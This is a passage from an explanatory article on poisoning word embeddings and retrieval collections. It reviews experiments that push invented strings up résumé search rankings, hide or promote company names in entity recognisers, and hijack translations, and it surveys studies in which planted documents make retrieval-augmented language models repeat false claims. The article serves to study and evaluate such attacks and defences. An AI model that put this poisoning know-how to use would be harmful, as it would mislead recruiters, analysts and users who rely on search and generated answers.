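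Diaz and colleagues also required each new word to appear in the results of a first search with the original query. They used the expanded query only to reorder the top 1,000 of those results. A made-up string could still enter the query if it appeared in a résumé that the first search had found, but it could not bring in a résumé that the first search had missed.

Other designs replace the fixed number K with a test that each new word must pass. In *Affect Enriched Word Embeddings for News Information Retrieval* (2019), a neighbour's cosine similarity must be above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, "latest" qualifies as a substitute for "recent" at 0.8, so the engine searches for "recent research about AI" or "latest research about AI". An attacker would then have to get the made-up word's similarity above the threshold, whatever its rank among the neighbours. In *Deep Neural Networks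 for Query Expansion using Word Embeddings*, Imani, Vakili and colleagues (2018) found that embedding neighbours often fail to help a search, and trained a classifier to pick out the useful ones. The classifier selects words by their vectors, so a made-up word whose vector resembles that of a useful word might well pass, though they did not test planted words.

### Why a unique string scores so highly

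Most engines that match words give more credit for rare words than for common ones. A match on "engineer" says little about a résumé in a collection full of engineers, while a match on "devops" narrows the field. A common measure of rarity is

ln(N / df)

where N is the number of documents in the collection and df is the number that contain the word. The résumé collection described below held about 2,360 documents. A word that appears in 200 of them has a factor of ln(2,360 / 200), or 2.5. A word that appears in only one has a factor of ln(2,360), or 7.8.

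A made-up string in one résumé therefore receives the largest factor the formula can give. The formula treats an invented word the same as a specialised word that is equally rare. Normally this doesn't matter, since nobody searches for an invented word, but query expansion adds the word to other people's searches.

Lucene, the open-source software behind many search engines, has a scoring function that adds up such factors and multiplies the sum by a number that depends on how many of the query words the document contains. In a simplified example, a recruiter searches for "devops", which appears in 200 résumés, and the engine adds one neighbour to the query, the invented word "brellin".

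| Words in the résumé | Sum of rarity factors | Share of query words matched | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "devops" and "brellin" | 10.2 | 2 of 2 | 10.2 |
| "brellin" only | 7.8 | 1 of 2 | 3.9 |
| "devops" only | 2.5 | 1 of 2 | 1.2 |

The résumé with both words scores about eight times as high as the other résumés that mention "devops". Real scores also depend on how often a word appears in a document and how long the document is, but these factors would rarely close a gap that large.

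A longer query reduces the advantage, because other résumés can get points from the remaining words. Adding more neighbours per word also reduces it, because some neighbours will be real words that appear in other résumés. If 100 applicants put the same string in their résumés, the string's factor would fall from 7.8 to 3.2.

### The résumé experiment

Schuster and colleagues imagined an applicant who wants a résumé to come up in searches for a technical term such as "iOS". Repeating "iOS" dozens of times would look odd to a recruiter, but a meaningless string of characters could pass for a Twitter or Skype handle. The applicant adds such a string to the résumé and adds text to Wikipedia that makes the string a close neighbour of "iOS" in embeddings trained on Wikipedia.

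The researchers built a search engine to test this. They collected about 2,000 résumés from a mailing list for cybersecurity professionals. Their queries were about 700 job titles from the same list, each containing "junior", "senior" or "lead". They indexed the résumés with Elasticsearch, a widely used search program based on Lucene, and expanded each query by adding the K nearest neighbours of every word in it.

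The researchers took the 20 most frequent words in the queries, leaving out words such as "software" that are too general to interest an attacker. Two had no vector in the embedding, which left 18 target words, including "Python", "devops", "cyber", "analyst", "startup" and "iOS". For each target word, they picked 20 random résumés that contained it, copied each one and added a different made-up string to every copy. They then added the 360 copies to the index alongside the originals.

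The researchers treated each copy as a separate attack, which aimed to make the string the target word's nearest neighbour in an embedding trained on the full Wikipedia. Only one string at a time can be a word's nearest neighbour, so rival applicants who targeted the same word would interfere with each other. Each cell in the table gives the number of target words, out of 18, for which the string came close enough, followed by the average number of sequences added in those cases.

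| Embedding | Nearest neighbour (K = 1) | Within the nearest 3 (K = 3) | Within the nearest 5 (K = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, smaller attack | 11 (61%); 211 | 17 (94%); 341 | 17 (94%); 341 |
| GloVe, larger attack | 17 (94%); 661 | 18 (100%); 649 | 18 (100%); 649 |
| SGNS | 7 (39%); 215 | 10 (56%); 278 | 11 (61%); 287 |

The larger attack on GloVe aimed for a similarity further above the estimated minimum needed. This took about three times as much text for the nearest-neighbour goal but worked for all but one of the target words. Even 661 sequences contain at most 7,271 words, about the length of a long magazine article.

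Schuster and colleagues then measured where the applicant's résumé appeared in the search results before the attack and after a string had successfully entered the embedding. These are the median ranks:

| Query | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target word alone | 88 → 1 | 103 → 5 | 107 → 10 |
| Full job title | 103 → 6 | 108 → 10 | 111 → 14 |

With one added neighbour and a one-word query, the typical résumé rose from 88th place to first. It ranked somewhat lower for full job titles and for larger values of K, as expected from the scoring formula.

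### Weighing the result

The averages for added text leave out the failures, so they understate how much text the smaller attack on GloVe needed. It reached first place for 11 target words with an average of 211 sequences. For K = 3, it succeeded with 17 words and the average rose to 341, so the six additional words must have needed an average of about 580. Some target words needed much more text than others, and an applicant who wants to appear in searches for "iOS" cannot simply switch to a word that needs less.

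The attack on SGNS was much less reliable. Schuster and colleagues write that several hundred sequences achieved "high success rates" there too, but the string became the nearest neighbour for only 7 of the 18 target words. Even with K = 5, the string was not on the list for 7 of the targets. In those cases the engine doesn't add it to the query, so the résumé should stay near 100th place. The improved ranks in the second table apply only to the successful cases.

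The researchers also say that if an engine shows ten results at a time, "the attacker's resume will appear on the first page". This fits most of the medians, but for full job titles with K = 5, the median rank was 14, which is on the second page. Even with a median rank of 10, up to half of the résumés could be on the second page or later.

All the altered résumés already contained the target word, so the experiment shows only that the attack can lift a relevant résumé from the middle of the results to the top, which is probably what most applicants would want. It didn't test résumés without the word. In the illustration above, though, a résumé with only "brellin" scores higher (3.9) than one with only "devops" (1.2), so the attack might also work for unqualified applicants, at least in one-word searches.

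Schuster and colleagues give conflicting values for the safety margin, the amount by which the attacker aims above the estimated threshold. Their results table lists margins of 0.1 and 0.2, while their summary of all the experiments lists 0.2 and 0.3 for this one. One of these pairs is presumably a mistake. The discrepancy does not change the success rates or the amounts of text, but someone repeating the experiment would not know which margins to use.

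The design of the engine probably matters more than these details. The engine Schuster and colleagues used appears, from their description, to have given added words the same weight as the original ones. In the scheme of Roy and colleagues, 100 added words share 40% of the weight, so the same string would count for far less. A developer who takes the simplest approach, adding a few neighbours at full weight, gets an engine much like the one in the experiment. Schuster and colleagues did not test a commercial recruiting system, and none of these studies shows how many such systems expand queries with a static embedding.

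### An applicant who adds a real word

An applicant could exploit query expansion without poisoning the embedding. If an engine adds "Android" to searches for "iOS", a résumé that mentions both will score higher. The applicant only has to find words near the target word in a public embedding and add one to the résumé.

Schuster and colleagues compared the two approaches by altering one résumé for each target word. They took the neighbours from the unpoisoned embedding when the applicant added a real word, and from the poisoned embedding when the applicant added a made-up string. The résumé with the made-up string ranked better for both kinds of query and for each value of K from 1 to 3, with ranks 2.5 times better on average.

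Most of this difference comes from the scoring formula. Other résumés also contain "Android", so the word is less rare and competitors benefit from it too. The researchers altered only one résumé per target word in this comparison because adding the neighbour to 20 résumés would have made it more common and lowered its value further. Unlike a strange handle, a real word also implies something about the applicant's skills, which a recruiter may ask about in an interview.

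Still, an improvement of 2.5 times is modest for the effort involved. Adding "Android" to a résumé takes a few seconds and works on the current engine. The made-up string works only if hundreds of sequences remain in Wikipedia until someone trains a new embedding, and if the recruiter's search engine is using that embedding before the application arrives. For most applicants, the real word would be better. Poisoning makes more sense for someone who can wait and wants to influence many searches over a long period, such as a company promoting a product name.

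### Search without a list of neighbours

Instead of using word embeddings to handle synonyms, developers can now ask a large language model to suggest related terms, or to draft a short answer to the query and then search with the words of that answer. A poisoned GloVe table has no effect on such a search engine because the engine never uses the table. The attacker would have to get the language model to produce the made-up word.

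Dense retrieval replaces word matching altogether. A contextual encoder turns the whole query into one vector and each document into another, and the engine returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) write that these systems first used encoders such as BERT and now increasingly use large language models, which lead the major search benchmarks. They add that exact word matching remains a strong method because it is fast and easy to interpret.

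A made-up string loses both of its advantages in dense retrieval, which has no list of neighbours for it to join and no rarity factor to raise the score of the only document that contains it. But dense retrieval is open to a different attack, in which someone adds misleading documents to the searched collection. Researchers often call this corpus poisoning too, although it leaves the encoder unchanged.

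| | Poisoning an embedding | Poisoning a searched collection |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker adds text | A training corpus, such as Wikipedia | The documents that people search |
| When it takes effect | After someone trains a new embedding and a developer adopts it | As soon as the engine indexes the documents |
| Which systems it affects | Any system that uses the embedding | Only systems that search that collection |
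| How to undo it | Replace or retrain the embedding | Delete the documents |

For the résumé attack, the applicant must both add text to Wikipedia and submit a résumé containing the made-up word. The résumé is harmless by itself, because a search engine with a clean embedding would treat the made-up word as an ordinary rare word.

### Poisoning the searched documents

Much of the recent research on this second attack concerns retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers a question using documents from a search. An attacker who gets a document into the search results can influence the answer, and the person asking may never look at the document.

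An attacker must first get the document retrieved. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, tested 11 collections with ordinary user queries. Malicious text not tailored to the search system never came up, but text tailored to a particular query came up almost every time with eight embedding models, including commercial services whose inner workings the attacker could not see.

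Li and colleagues got much lower success rates with several recent models, even though their attacker had full access to each model. They added 50 short documents to collections of millions and measured the share of test queries for which at least one of the 50 reached the top 20 results. The table shows the results, in per cent, for five of the eight models they tested on three standard sets of questions.

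| Model | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 94.8 | 89.3 | 99.5 |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2 | 6.1 | 55.0 |
| Linq | 14.8 | 0.7 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3 | 5.2 | 0.3 | 11.0 |
| GTE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Contriever and BGE-M3 are encoders of the older BERT type, and the other three are based on large language models. Contriever did so badly partly because it compares vectors by their dot product, which grows with vector length. A document with an unusually long vector can therefore score well for many queries. Cosine similarity avoids this because it ignores length.

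The two studies probably disagree because they gave the attacker different tasks. Chang and colleagues tailored each text to one known query, while Li and colleagues tested their documents on queries the attacker had not seen. It is much easier to get a document retrieved for one query than for thousands. When Li and colleagues tried documents prepared for one model on the others, the success rate was below 1% for every pair of models. An attacker therefore seems to need some access to the model in use, although Chang and colleagues found that the ordinary paid interface was enough. Li and colleagues did not test attackers who first build an imitation of the target model, which they warn might work better.

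An attacker who can get one document retrieved can fill the top results with a small group of such documents. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, added ten documents about one question to a collection of 100,000, and these filled the top ten places. Each document contained a false claim with an invented code that could not have appeared in an answer by accident. The language model repeated the claim in 88% of its answers, and never did so without the planted documents.

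Pathak and Sharma also tested whether a filter could reject such documents at upload. A filter set to reject 1% of legitimate uploads caught only 4.2% of the attacks, because ten planted documents on one narrow subject look much like a genuine batch of specialist documents. A detector that also considered which queries retrieved the documents caught all the attacks at the same false-alarm rate. Search operators may therefore learn more from monitoring results than from inspecting each upload.

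Most of these experiments use a simpler search system than many companies do. In practice, developers often divide long documents into short passages, called chunks, and index each one separately. A second model, called a reranker, then reads the query with each of the best chunks and reorders the chunks. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, tested three existing attacks with and without chunking and reranking. They counted an attack as successful when the language model gave the attacker's chosen answer.

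| Attack | Search alone | With chunks and a reranker |
|---|---|---|
| Three existing attacks | 84–96% | 12–37% |
| Attack redesigned for these systems | 90–96% | 89–96% |

Splitting a document into chunks can separate the part that gets it retrieved from the part that carries the false claim. A reranker also gives higher scores to passages that read well and answer the question directly, which many of the planted texts did not do. Nie and colleagues then designed planted passages that could stand alone and answer the question, and these worked almost as well as if the extra stages had not been there. Four existing defences lowered the redesigned attack's success rate to between 65% and 86%. Chunking and reranking therefore help mainly against attackers who do not expect them.

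None of these studies tested a reranker on the résumé attack. It would probably do better there, because the made-up string gives it nothing to score except a meaningless handle. The string could still move the résumé from about 100th place onto the shortlist that the reranker scores, but the résumé's position would then depend mainly on the rest of its text.

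## Recognising names: how a company can be hidden or made visible

Named entity recognition, which labels names by type, underlies software for search, redaction and compliance screening, as Chaganti notes in *On-Device Named-Entity Recognition* (2026). A bank that scans the news for companies it lends to could miss a story if its software labels a company's name as a town.

A poisoned embedding can cause this mistake, but less directly than in search, because a recogniser also uses the rest of the sentence.

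### Two clues to an unfamiliar name

New companies appear faster than anyone can label sentences about them, so a recogniser constantly has to process names that were not in its training data. One example would be "Tavrick" in the tweet "Tavrick is hiring again", where Tavrick is a company invented for this example.

One clue to a name's type is the sentence around it. *Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions* (Agarwal, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives examples where this clue is enough on its own. Only an organisation fits in "The CEO of X resigned", and only a place fits in "The flight to X leaves in two hours". The tweet about Tavrick is less clear, because companies, town councils and restaurant owners all hire people.

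The other clue is the name's vector. If people have often mentioned Tavrick alongside shares, products and customer service, its vector will lie near those of other companies. Agarwal and colleagues count a name as "seen in training" if its vector is similar to those of names that did appear in the training data. They cite an earlier experiment with the word "france". In an embedding trained only on a small labelled dataset, its nearest neighbours included "persuade" and "blackstock". After training on Wikipedia and news, they were "austria", "belgium", "germany" and "italy".

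Suppose the recogniser gives each possible label a score from each clue and picks the label with the highest total. These scores are invented:

| Clue | Company | Place | Person | Not a name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is hiring again" | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Original vector | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | **2.7** | **0.8** | **1.0** | **0.7** |
| Vector after an attack | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
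| **New total** | **1.7** | **2.5** | **1.0** | **0.5** |

With the original vector, the recogniser labels Tavrick as a company. If an attacker moves the vector towards those of places, the recogniser labels Tavrick as a place in the same tweet. A clearer sentence could prevent the error. If "The CEO of Tavrick resigned" scored 3.0 for company and 0.2 for place, company would still score higher after the attack, by 3.2 to 2.2. Real recognisers combine the clues inside a neural network instead of adding two separate scores, but the clues can conflict in the same way.

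### How much the vector matters

Agarwal and colleagues measured the two clues separately by training recognisers that could use only one of them. They scored each recogniser by F1, which combines precision P, the share of the recogniser's labels that are correct, with recall R, the share of the names in the text that it labels correctly:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

If a text has 100 names and a recogniser labels 50, 40 of them correctly, its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.4 and its F1 is 0.53. Researchers usually multiply F1 by 100. The table shows the results on two sets of news articles, CoNLL and MUC-6, and on Wikipedia articles.

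| What the recogniser could use | CoNLL | MUC-6 | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of words from the labelled sentences | 67.7 | 65.2 | 39.8 |
| The word's own GloVe vector | 77.2 | 73.4 | 53.4 |
| Only the words around it | 59.8 | 61.1 | 30.2 |
| The word and its surroundings | 91.0 | 90.9 | 63.6 |

The vector alone did better than the surrounding words alone in all three cases. Its lead on CoNLL is somewhat inflated, because about 65% of the words in test names also appeared in training. On Wikipedia only about 42% did, and the vector still led by 23 points. It also beat the simple list there by 14 points, apparently mostly because the list contains nothing about words outside the labelled sentences. An attacker who moves the vector of a name absent from those sentences interferes with this advantage.

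People also struggle to classify a name from context alone. Agarwal and colleagues hid one word in each of 200 sentences that the context-only recogniser had got wrong, and asked human annotators what type of word was missing. The majority answer was right in only 23.5% of cases. It therefore makes sense for a recogniser to rely on the word's vector, even though this can lead to errors when the vector is wrong.

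### What newer text does for new names

Ordinary changes to a corpus affect name recognition too. GloVe's developers published their original vectors in 2014, before words such as "covid" existed. When Carlson and colleagues retrained GloVe on newer text, they tested the old and new vectors in Stanza, a language-processing toolkit from Stanford. They trained a separate recogniser on each set of vectors and kept the vectors frozen. In one example, a sentence about a court investigation into Bolsonaro, then president of Brazil, the recogniser using the 2014 vectors labelled him as a place, while the one using the 2024 vectors labelled him as a person.

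The table compares F1 scores on two datasets with recent names. WNUT 2017 contains social media posts, and Worldwide contains English-language news articles published outside the United States in 2023.

| Numbers per word | WNUT 2017, 2014 vectors | WNUT 2017, 2024 vectors | Worldwide, 2014 vectors | Worldwide, 2024 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 32.95 | 35.65 | 82.10 | 84.64 |
| 100 | 36.48 | 36.33 | 85.29 | 85.55 |
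| 200 | 35.68 | 37.46 | 84.41 | 85.68 |
| 300 | 36.64 | 37.17 | 84.53 | 84.89 |

Carlson and colleagues write that the new vectors "consistently outperform" the old ones on WNUT 2017, but the new vectors did slightly worse at 100 numbers per word. Most of the gains are between about half a point and three points. Newer text is probably not the only reason, since the new corpus also has about twice as many words as the old one. On the original CoNLL test, which uses news articles from the 1990s, the old and new vectors scored almost the same.

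These vectors come from Wikipedia and an archive of newswire. Carlson and colleagues also trained vectors on part of Dolma, a large public collection of text for training language models. The Stanford NLP Group offers both kinds of vectors as free downloads. The two corpora differ greatly in how much of their text the public can write.

| Corpus | Source | Amount | Can the public add text? |
|---|---|---|---|
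| Wikipedia and newswire | Wikipedia, July 2024 | 26% of the corpus by size | Yes |
| | Gigaword newswire, 1994–2010 | 74% | No |
| Dolma | Common Crawl web pages | 87.2 billion words | Yes, on their own sites |
| | C4 web pages, up to 2019 | 60 billion | Yes, on their own sites |
| | Reddit | 68.9 billion | Yes |
| | Project Gutenberg books | 2.3 billion | Not directly |

About 99% of the Dolma text comes from sources that the public can write to, compared with about a quarter of the other corpus. The Dolma table also had the best scores on recent names, with 39.44 on WNUT 2017 and 86.23 on Worldwide. New names appear quickly on social media and web pages because anyone can post there, including an attacker.

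Some of these sources would be more useful to an attacker than others. Carlson and colleagues took all of Dolma's Reddit text but only 5% of its Common Crawl text and 40% of its C4 text, so they would have left out much of what someone planted on a web page. They also kept at most 1.2 million different words, so a made-up name would have to appear often enough to be among them.

### Setting up the attack

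Schuster and colleagues tested both ways of misleading a recogniser. In one experiment, they tried to hide companies by getting the recogniser to label company names as something else. A company that attracts many complaints on Twitter might want this if regulators or journalists use software to count the complaints. In the other, they tried to make the recogniser more likely to label a new name as a company, which might suit a start-up that wants to appear in lists of trending businesses.

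They trained the embedding on the 45 million tweets and tested it on WNUT 2017. *Results of the WNUT2017 Shared Task on Novel and Emerging Entity Recognition* describes this dataset, which Derczynski, Nichols and colleagues built to test how well recognisers handle new and rare names. The training part contains about 65,000 words of labelled tweets. The development part, for tuning a recogniser, comes from YouTube comments, and the test part comes from Reddit, Twitter and the question-and-answer site StackExchange. To keep familiar names out of these two parts, the organisers removed every text that contained a name from the training tweets. By Chaganti's count, 98% of the names in the test part do not appear in training, compared with 46% in CoNLL.

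The posts are hard even for people. Human experts struggled to spot the name "kktny" in the tweet "so.. kktny in 30 mins?!", one of the organisers' examples. Companies were among the hardest types to recognise in the 2017 competition. Recognisers confused them with products and with groups such as bands and sports teams. "Amazon" is usually a company, but in "Amazon Web Services" it is part of a product name. A company's name also sometimes stands for its headquarters.

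Schuster and colleagues used about 65 company names that consist of one word and never appear as companies in the training data. They trained two recognisers:

- The simpler one received only word vectors and had an F1 of 32.
- The fuller one also received information about the letters in each word and about its context, and had an F1 of 42.

The fuller recogniser's score of 42 matches the best entry in the 2017 competition, which scored 41.86, so it was a reasonable system for its time on a difficult test.

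### Hiding a company

To hide the companies, the researchers used the proximity goal, adding text to move each name towards place names and away from other company names. They tried several amounts of text. The table shows how many of the roughly 65 names received each label before the attack and after the attack that added the most text.

| Label | Fuller recogniser | Simpler recogniser |
|---|---|---|
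| Company (correct) | 12 → 6 | 5 → 1 |
| Place (wrong) | 4 → 19 | 4 → 22 |

Smaller amounts of text had little effect, as one would expect for names with established associations. The fuller recogniser still found half of the companies it had found before, while the simpler one found only a fifth.

The recognisers missed most of the companies even without an attack. The fuller one correctly labelled only 12 of about 65 (18%), so the attack could remove at most 12 correct labels, which makes the change in correct labels a weak measure of how far the attack can go. The rise in wrong labels is stronger evidence. After the attack, the fuller recogniser mistook 15 more companies for places, and the simpler one 18 more.

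These increases are larger than the number of correct labels lost, so many of the new mistakes must involve companies that the recogniser had previously missed or given a different wrong label. The fuller recogniser labelled 16 of the names as companies or places before the attack and 25 afterwards. The attack made the companies harder to find for software that looks only for companies, but software that collects every kind of name might have picked up more of them than before, with the wrong label.

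Results would vary somewhat even without an attack. When Carlson and colleagues replaced their 300-number vectors from 2014 with those from 2024, their recogniser labelled five more company words correctly on WNUT 2017 and mistook six fewer for places. They used different corpora and a different recogniser, so the comparison is rough. It suggests that an ordinary new embedding could account for a change of about six correct labels, but probably not for 15 or 18 more companies mistaken for places. The two recognisers given the poisoned embedding also changed in the same direction, but because they shared it, they are not independent tests.

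### Making a new name visible

To make a company visible, Schuster and colleagues invented a name and added text to bring its vector close to those of known companies. The invented name didn't appear in WNUT 2017, so they took the dataset's sentences about real companies and replaced each company's vector with that of the invented name. This tested the new vector in posts that people had actually written, rather than in the researchers' own sentences, which might have made the task too easy.

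| Added sequences | Fuller recogniser: labelled as a company | Simpler recogniser: labelled as a company |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 0 |
| 250 | 13 | 8 |
| 2,500 | 25 | 18 |

The starting figures of 7 and 0 are lower than the 12 and 5 in the hiding experiment, presumably because an uninformative vector had replaced the companies' own. With 250 added sequences (at most 2,750 words), recognition was slightly better with the poisoned vector than with the companies' own vectors. With 2,500 sequences, the fuller recogniser found about twice as many companies as it had with their own vectors, and the simpler one found more than three times as many.

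Since a new name has no earlier associations, the attacker can put it closer to well-known companies than most real companies are. People mention a real company in many contexts, such as posts about its buildings, the football team it sponsors or its founder, and these mentions pull its vector in several directions.

*Humpty Dumpty* describes this experiment inconsistently. According to the main text, the researchers moved the new name towards places, but their table of aims lists companies. The table is almost certainly right, because moving the name towards places should have reduced the number of "company" labels it received, and that number went up.

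Every company in this test had the same vector, yet the simpler recogniser labelled only 18 of about 65 as companies after the largest attack, so the other words in the posts must have made the difference. An attacker can therefore raise the chance that a recogniser picks out a name, but cannot guarantee this in every post.

### Protection from spelling and context

The fuller recogniser also used a name's letters and context, which the attacker did not change. Letters can suggest a name's type, as with the ending "-ov" in many Slavic surnames, and context can rule out some labels. *Rethinking Generalization of Neural Models* (2020) reports that pretrained vectors for words and for characters both greatly improve the labelling of unseen names and complement each other. A recogniser with both should therefore depend less on a single poisoned vector.

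The extra information helped the fuller recogniser keep half of its correct labels when the attacker tried to hide companies. It did not help when the attacker promoted a new name, since the number of company labels rose by 18 in both recognisers. Letters probably help least with invented names, because an attacker can choose a spelling that looks like a company name.

Better use of context might offer more protection. *Contextualized Embeddings in Named-Entity Recognition* (Taillé, Guigue and Gallinari, 2020) compared static vectors with contextual ones, which depend on the sentence, in recognisers trained on news. The contextual vectors raised F1 by at most 1.2% on similar news but by up to 13% on WNUT 2017, where nearly all the names are new. *NERsocial* (2024) reports WNUT 2017 scores of 53, 59 and 61 for the contextual encoders BERT, DeBERTa and RoBERTa, well above the 42 that the fuller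 recogniser in the attack scored.

Recognising new companies is still difficult. In 2026, Chaganti tested nine recognisers small enough to run on a personal computer, without training them further for the task. GLiNER-large, a contextual encoder built for name recognition, did best on a sample of WNUT 2017, with an F1 of 59.9 overall and 48.3 on organisations. Such recognisers do not use a GloVe table, so an attack on GloVe cannot affect them. However, *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models* (2023) describes another kind of attack, which targets pretrained encoders, and also tests it on name recognition.

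### Why an accuracy test would miss it

Developers usually check a new embedding by training a recogniser with it and measuring its overall F1 score. In the experiments by Schuster and colleagues, this score barely changed, even though the labels of the chosen companies changed greatly.

An attack on company names changes the overall F1 score little, because only 66 of the roughly 1,070 names in the WNUT 2017 test set are companies. Suppose a recogniser gives 1,070 labels and gets 450 right, for an F1 of 42.1. If the attack removes six correct company labels and adds 15 wrong place labels, F1 falls to 41.3. This drop of about 0.7 points is slightly less than the gap between the 100-number and 200-number vectors from 2014 in the tests by Carlson and colleagues, so a developer would have no reason to suspect an attack.

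Separate scores for each type of name would be more informative, particularly a count of companies mistaken for places. But with so few companies in the test, a change of five or six could come from a new embedding alone, and an attacker who targeted a single company would barely change the count. The recogniser's confidence may not help much either. Chaganti found that a smaller version of GLiNER was more confident in posts where its labels were correct, but not less confident in posts with more unfamiliar names.

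An attack that promotes a made-up name is even harder to catch with an accuracy test. The name does not appear in any existing test set, so its vector cannot affect the score. To detect the attack, the developer would have to know the name already and write or collect sentences that contain it.

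## Translation: how a new word takes on another word's meaning in several languages

A program can line up an English embedding with one in another language using only a few thousand known translations, then use the pair as a bilingual dictionary. If an attacker has added text that places a made-up English word beside "coffee", the program may translate the word as "café" in Spanish, "Kaffee" in German and "caffè" in Italian, even though the attacker wrote nothing in those languages.

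### Lining up two languages

Training starts from random numbers, so "coffee" in the English table and "café" in the Spanish one may point in different directions. The distances between words are more similar across the two tables, because "coffee" relates to "cup" and "morning" much as "café" relates to "taza" and "mañana". Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, plotted the English and Spanish words for the numbers one to five and found that the two sets formed similar shapes. This suggested that rotating and rescaling one table might align it with the other.

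They trained a separate embedding for each language and looked up the 5,000 most frequent words in Google Translate. They then searched for the matrix W that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ |W x − z|²

Here x is the vector of an English word, z is the vector of its Spanish translation, and the sum runs over the known pairs. Multiplying x by W gives a new vector whose numbers are weighted sums of the numbers in x. With 300 numbers per word, W has 300 × 300 = 90,000 weights. To translate a word outside the known pairs, the program computes W x and picks the Spanish word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result.

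Many later versions require W to be orthogonal, so it can rotate or reflect the space but not stretch it. Conneau, Lample and colleagues used this version in MUSE, a free tool from Facebook. In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017), they point out that an orthogonal map preserves all distances and dot products, so each English word keeps the same English neighbours.

The restriction also makes the best map easier to find. Each term of the sum expands to

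|W x − z|² = |x|² + |z|² − 2 (W x · z)

An orthogonal W does not change the length of x, so only the last term depends on W. The best map therefore maximizes the sum of the dot products W x · z. A standard matrix calculation, the singular value decomposition, gives this map directly.

### A rotation in two dimensions

Here are two invented tables with two numbers per word:

| English | Vector | Spanish | Vector |
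|---|---|---|---|
| tea | (1, 0) | té | (0.6, 0.8) |
| cup | (0, 1) | taza | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| coffee | (0.8, 0.6) | café | (0.28, 0.96) |

Suppose the program knows that "tea" means "té" and "cup" means "taza", and has to work out "coffee". A rotation by an angle θ turns (1, 0) into (cos θ, sin θ) and (0, 1) into (−sin θ, cos θ). For the two known pairs, the dot products add up to

1.2 cos θ + 1.6 sin θ

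This is largest when tan θ = 1.6 / 1.2, which gives an angle of about 53 degrees, with cos θ = 0.6 and sin θ = 0.8. The rotation puts "tea" exactly on "té" and "cup" exactly on "taza". It takes "coffee" to

(0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8, 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6) = (0, 1)

No Spanish word lies at exactly that point. The closest is "café", with a similarity of 0.96, followed by "té" with 0.80 and "taza" with 0.60. The program still gives the correct translation.

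Suppose an attacker has placed the made-up word "brellin" at (0.6, 0.8), where its similarity to "coffee" is 0.96. ("Té" has the same coordinates, but coordinates from separately trained tables can't be compared before the rotation.) The same rotation moves "brellin" to (−0.28, 0.96), where its similarity is 0.84 to "café", 0.80 to "taza" and 0.60 to "té". The program therefore translates it as "café", which scores only slightly higher than "taza".

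The margin is small because two errors add up. "Brellin" is about 16 degrees away from "coffee", and the rotated "coffee" is another 16 degrees from "café" in the same direction. If "brellin" had been on the other side of "coffee", the errors would have cancelled and "brellin" would have landed exactly on "café". In 300 dimensions, two unrelated errors usually lie nearly at right angles, so they only partly add up. The similarity between "brellin" and "café" would then be about 0.96 × 0.96, or 0.92.

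### Why the attacker does not need to know the map

A newly invented word isn't in any bilingual dictionary, so it has no effect on the map. The program still applies the map to it, as it does to every other English word. If s is the vector of the made-up word and t is that of the target word, an orthogonal map gives

cos(W s, W t) = cos(s, t)

Two words that are close in the English table stay just as close when the table is mapped to Spanish, German or any other language. The attacker can therefore aim for the rank goal in English alone, without knowing the map, and the same added text works for every language that somebody later aligns with the poisoned table.

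This argument does not depend much on how the developer builds the map. *Loss in Translation* (2018) reports that word vectors line up just as well without the orthogonality requirement. A map that stretches the space multiplies the distance between two words by at most its largest stretch factor, so words that start very close together stay fairly close. MUSE can also learn a map with no known pairs. It first learns a rotation that makes the English vectors hard to tell apart from the Spanish ones, then uses the best matches among frequent words as its dictionary. Conneau and colleagues used only the 50,000 most frequent words in the first step, so a rare made-up word would have no influence there either.

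A single map for the whole vocabulary is only an approximation. *Characterizing Departures from Linearity in Word Translation* (2018) describes separate maps for the regions around particular words, such as "multivitamins". The farther apart two regions were, the more their best maps differed. Several maps would probably not stop the attack, because the made-up word and its target lie in the same region and would go through the same map or very similar ones.

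### The translation experiment

Schuster and colleagues tested this with 50 English target words from the MUSE dictionary that had known translations in Spanish, German and Italian. For each target, they made up a new word and added text to Wikipedia to make the new word the target's nearest neighbour. They trained a 300-dimensional GloVe table on the altered text and downloaded ready-made Spanish, German and Italian tables, which the attack had not changed. MUSE then learned a map into each language from 5,000 known translation pairs.

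The researchers first checked whether MUSE translated the target word correctly. For the targets it got right, they counted how often it gave the made-up word the same translation. Multiplying the two percentages gives the share of all target words for which both the normal translation and the attack worked.

| Language | Target words translated correctly | Attack success among those | Success over all target words |
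|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 82% | 72% | 59% |
| German | 76% | 51% | 39% |
| Italian | 69% | 58% | 40% |

The attack therefore worked for about 30 of the 50 words in Spanish and about 20 in each of the other languages. If the translator offers ten candidates instead of one, the overall success rates rise to about 80% in Spanish, 59% in German and 64% in Italian. A person who picks from the list might notice that the attacker's intended translation makes no sense in the sentence, but a program that always takes the top candidate would use that translation whenever it ranked first.

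The paper's abstract describes new words that translate to a chosen word "regardless of the language". The attack was designed to do this, but by this count at most 39% of the made-up words worked in all three languages, since only 39% worked in German. The researchers don't report the exact figure for all three.

The added text was hard to spot from word counts because no target word became more than 3% more frequent in Wikipedia. The researchers ran the experiment only on the kind of table that had been easiest to attack in the benchmark, and did not repeat it with SGNS. They also used only made-up words, which are easier to place than a real product name that people already write about.

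### Why a better translator is easier to fool

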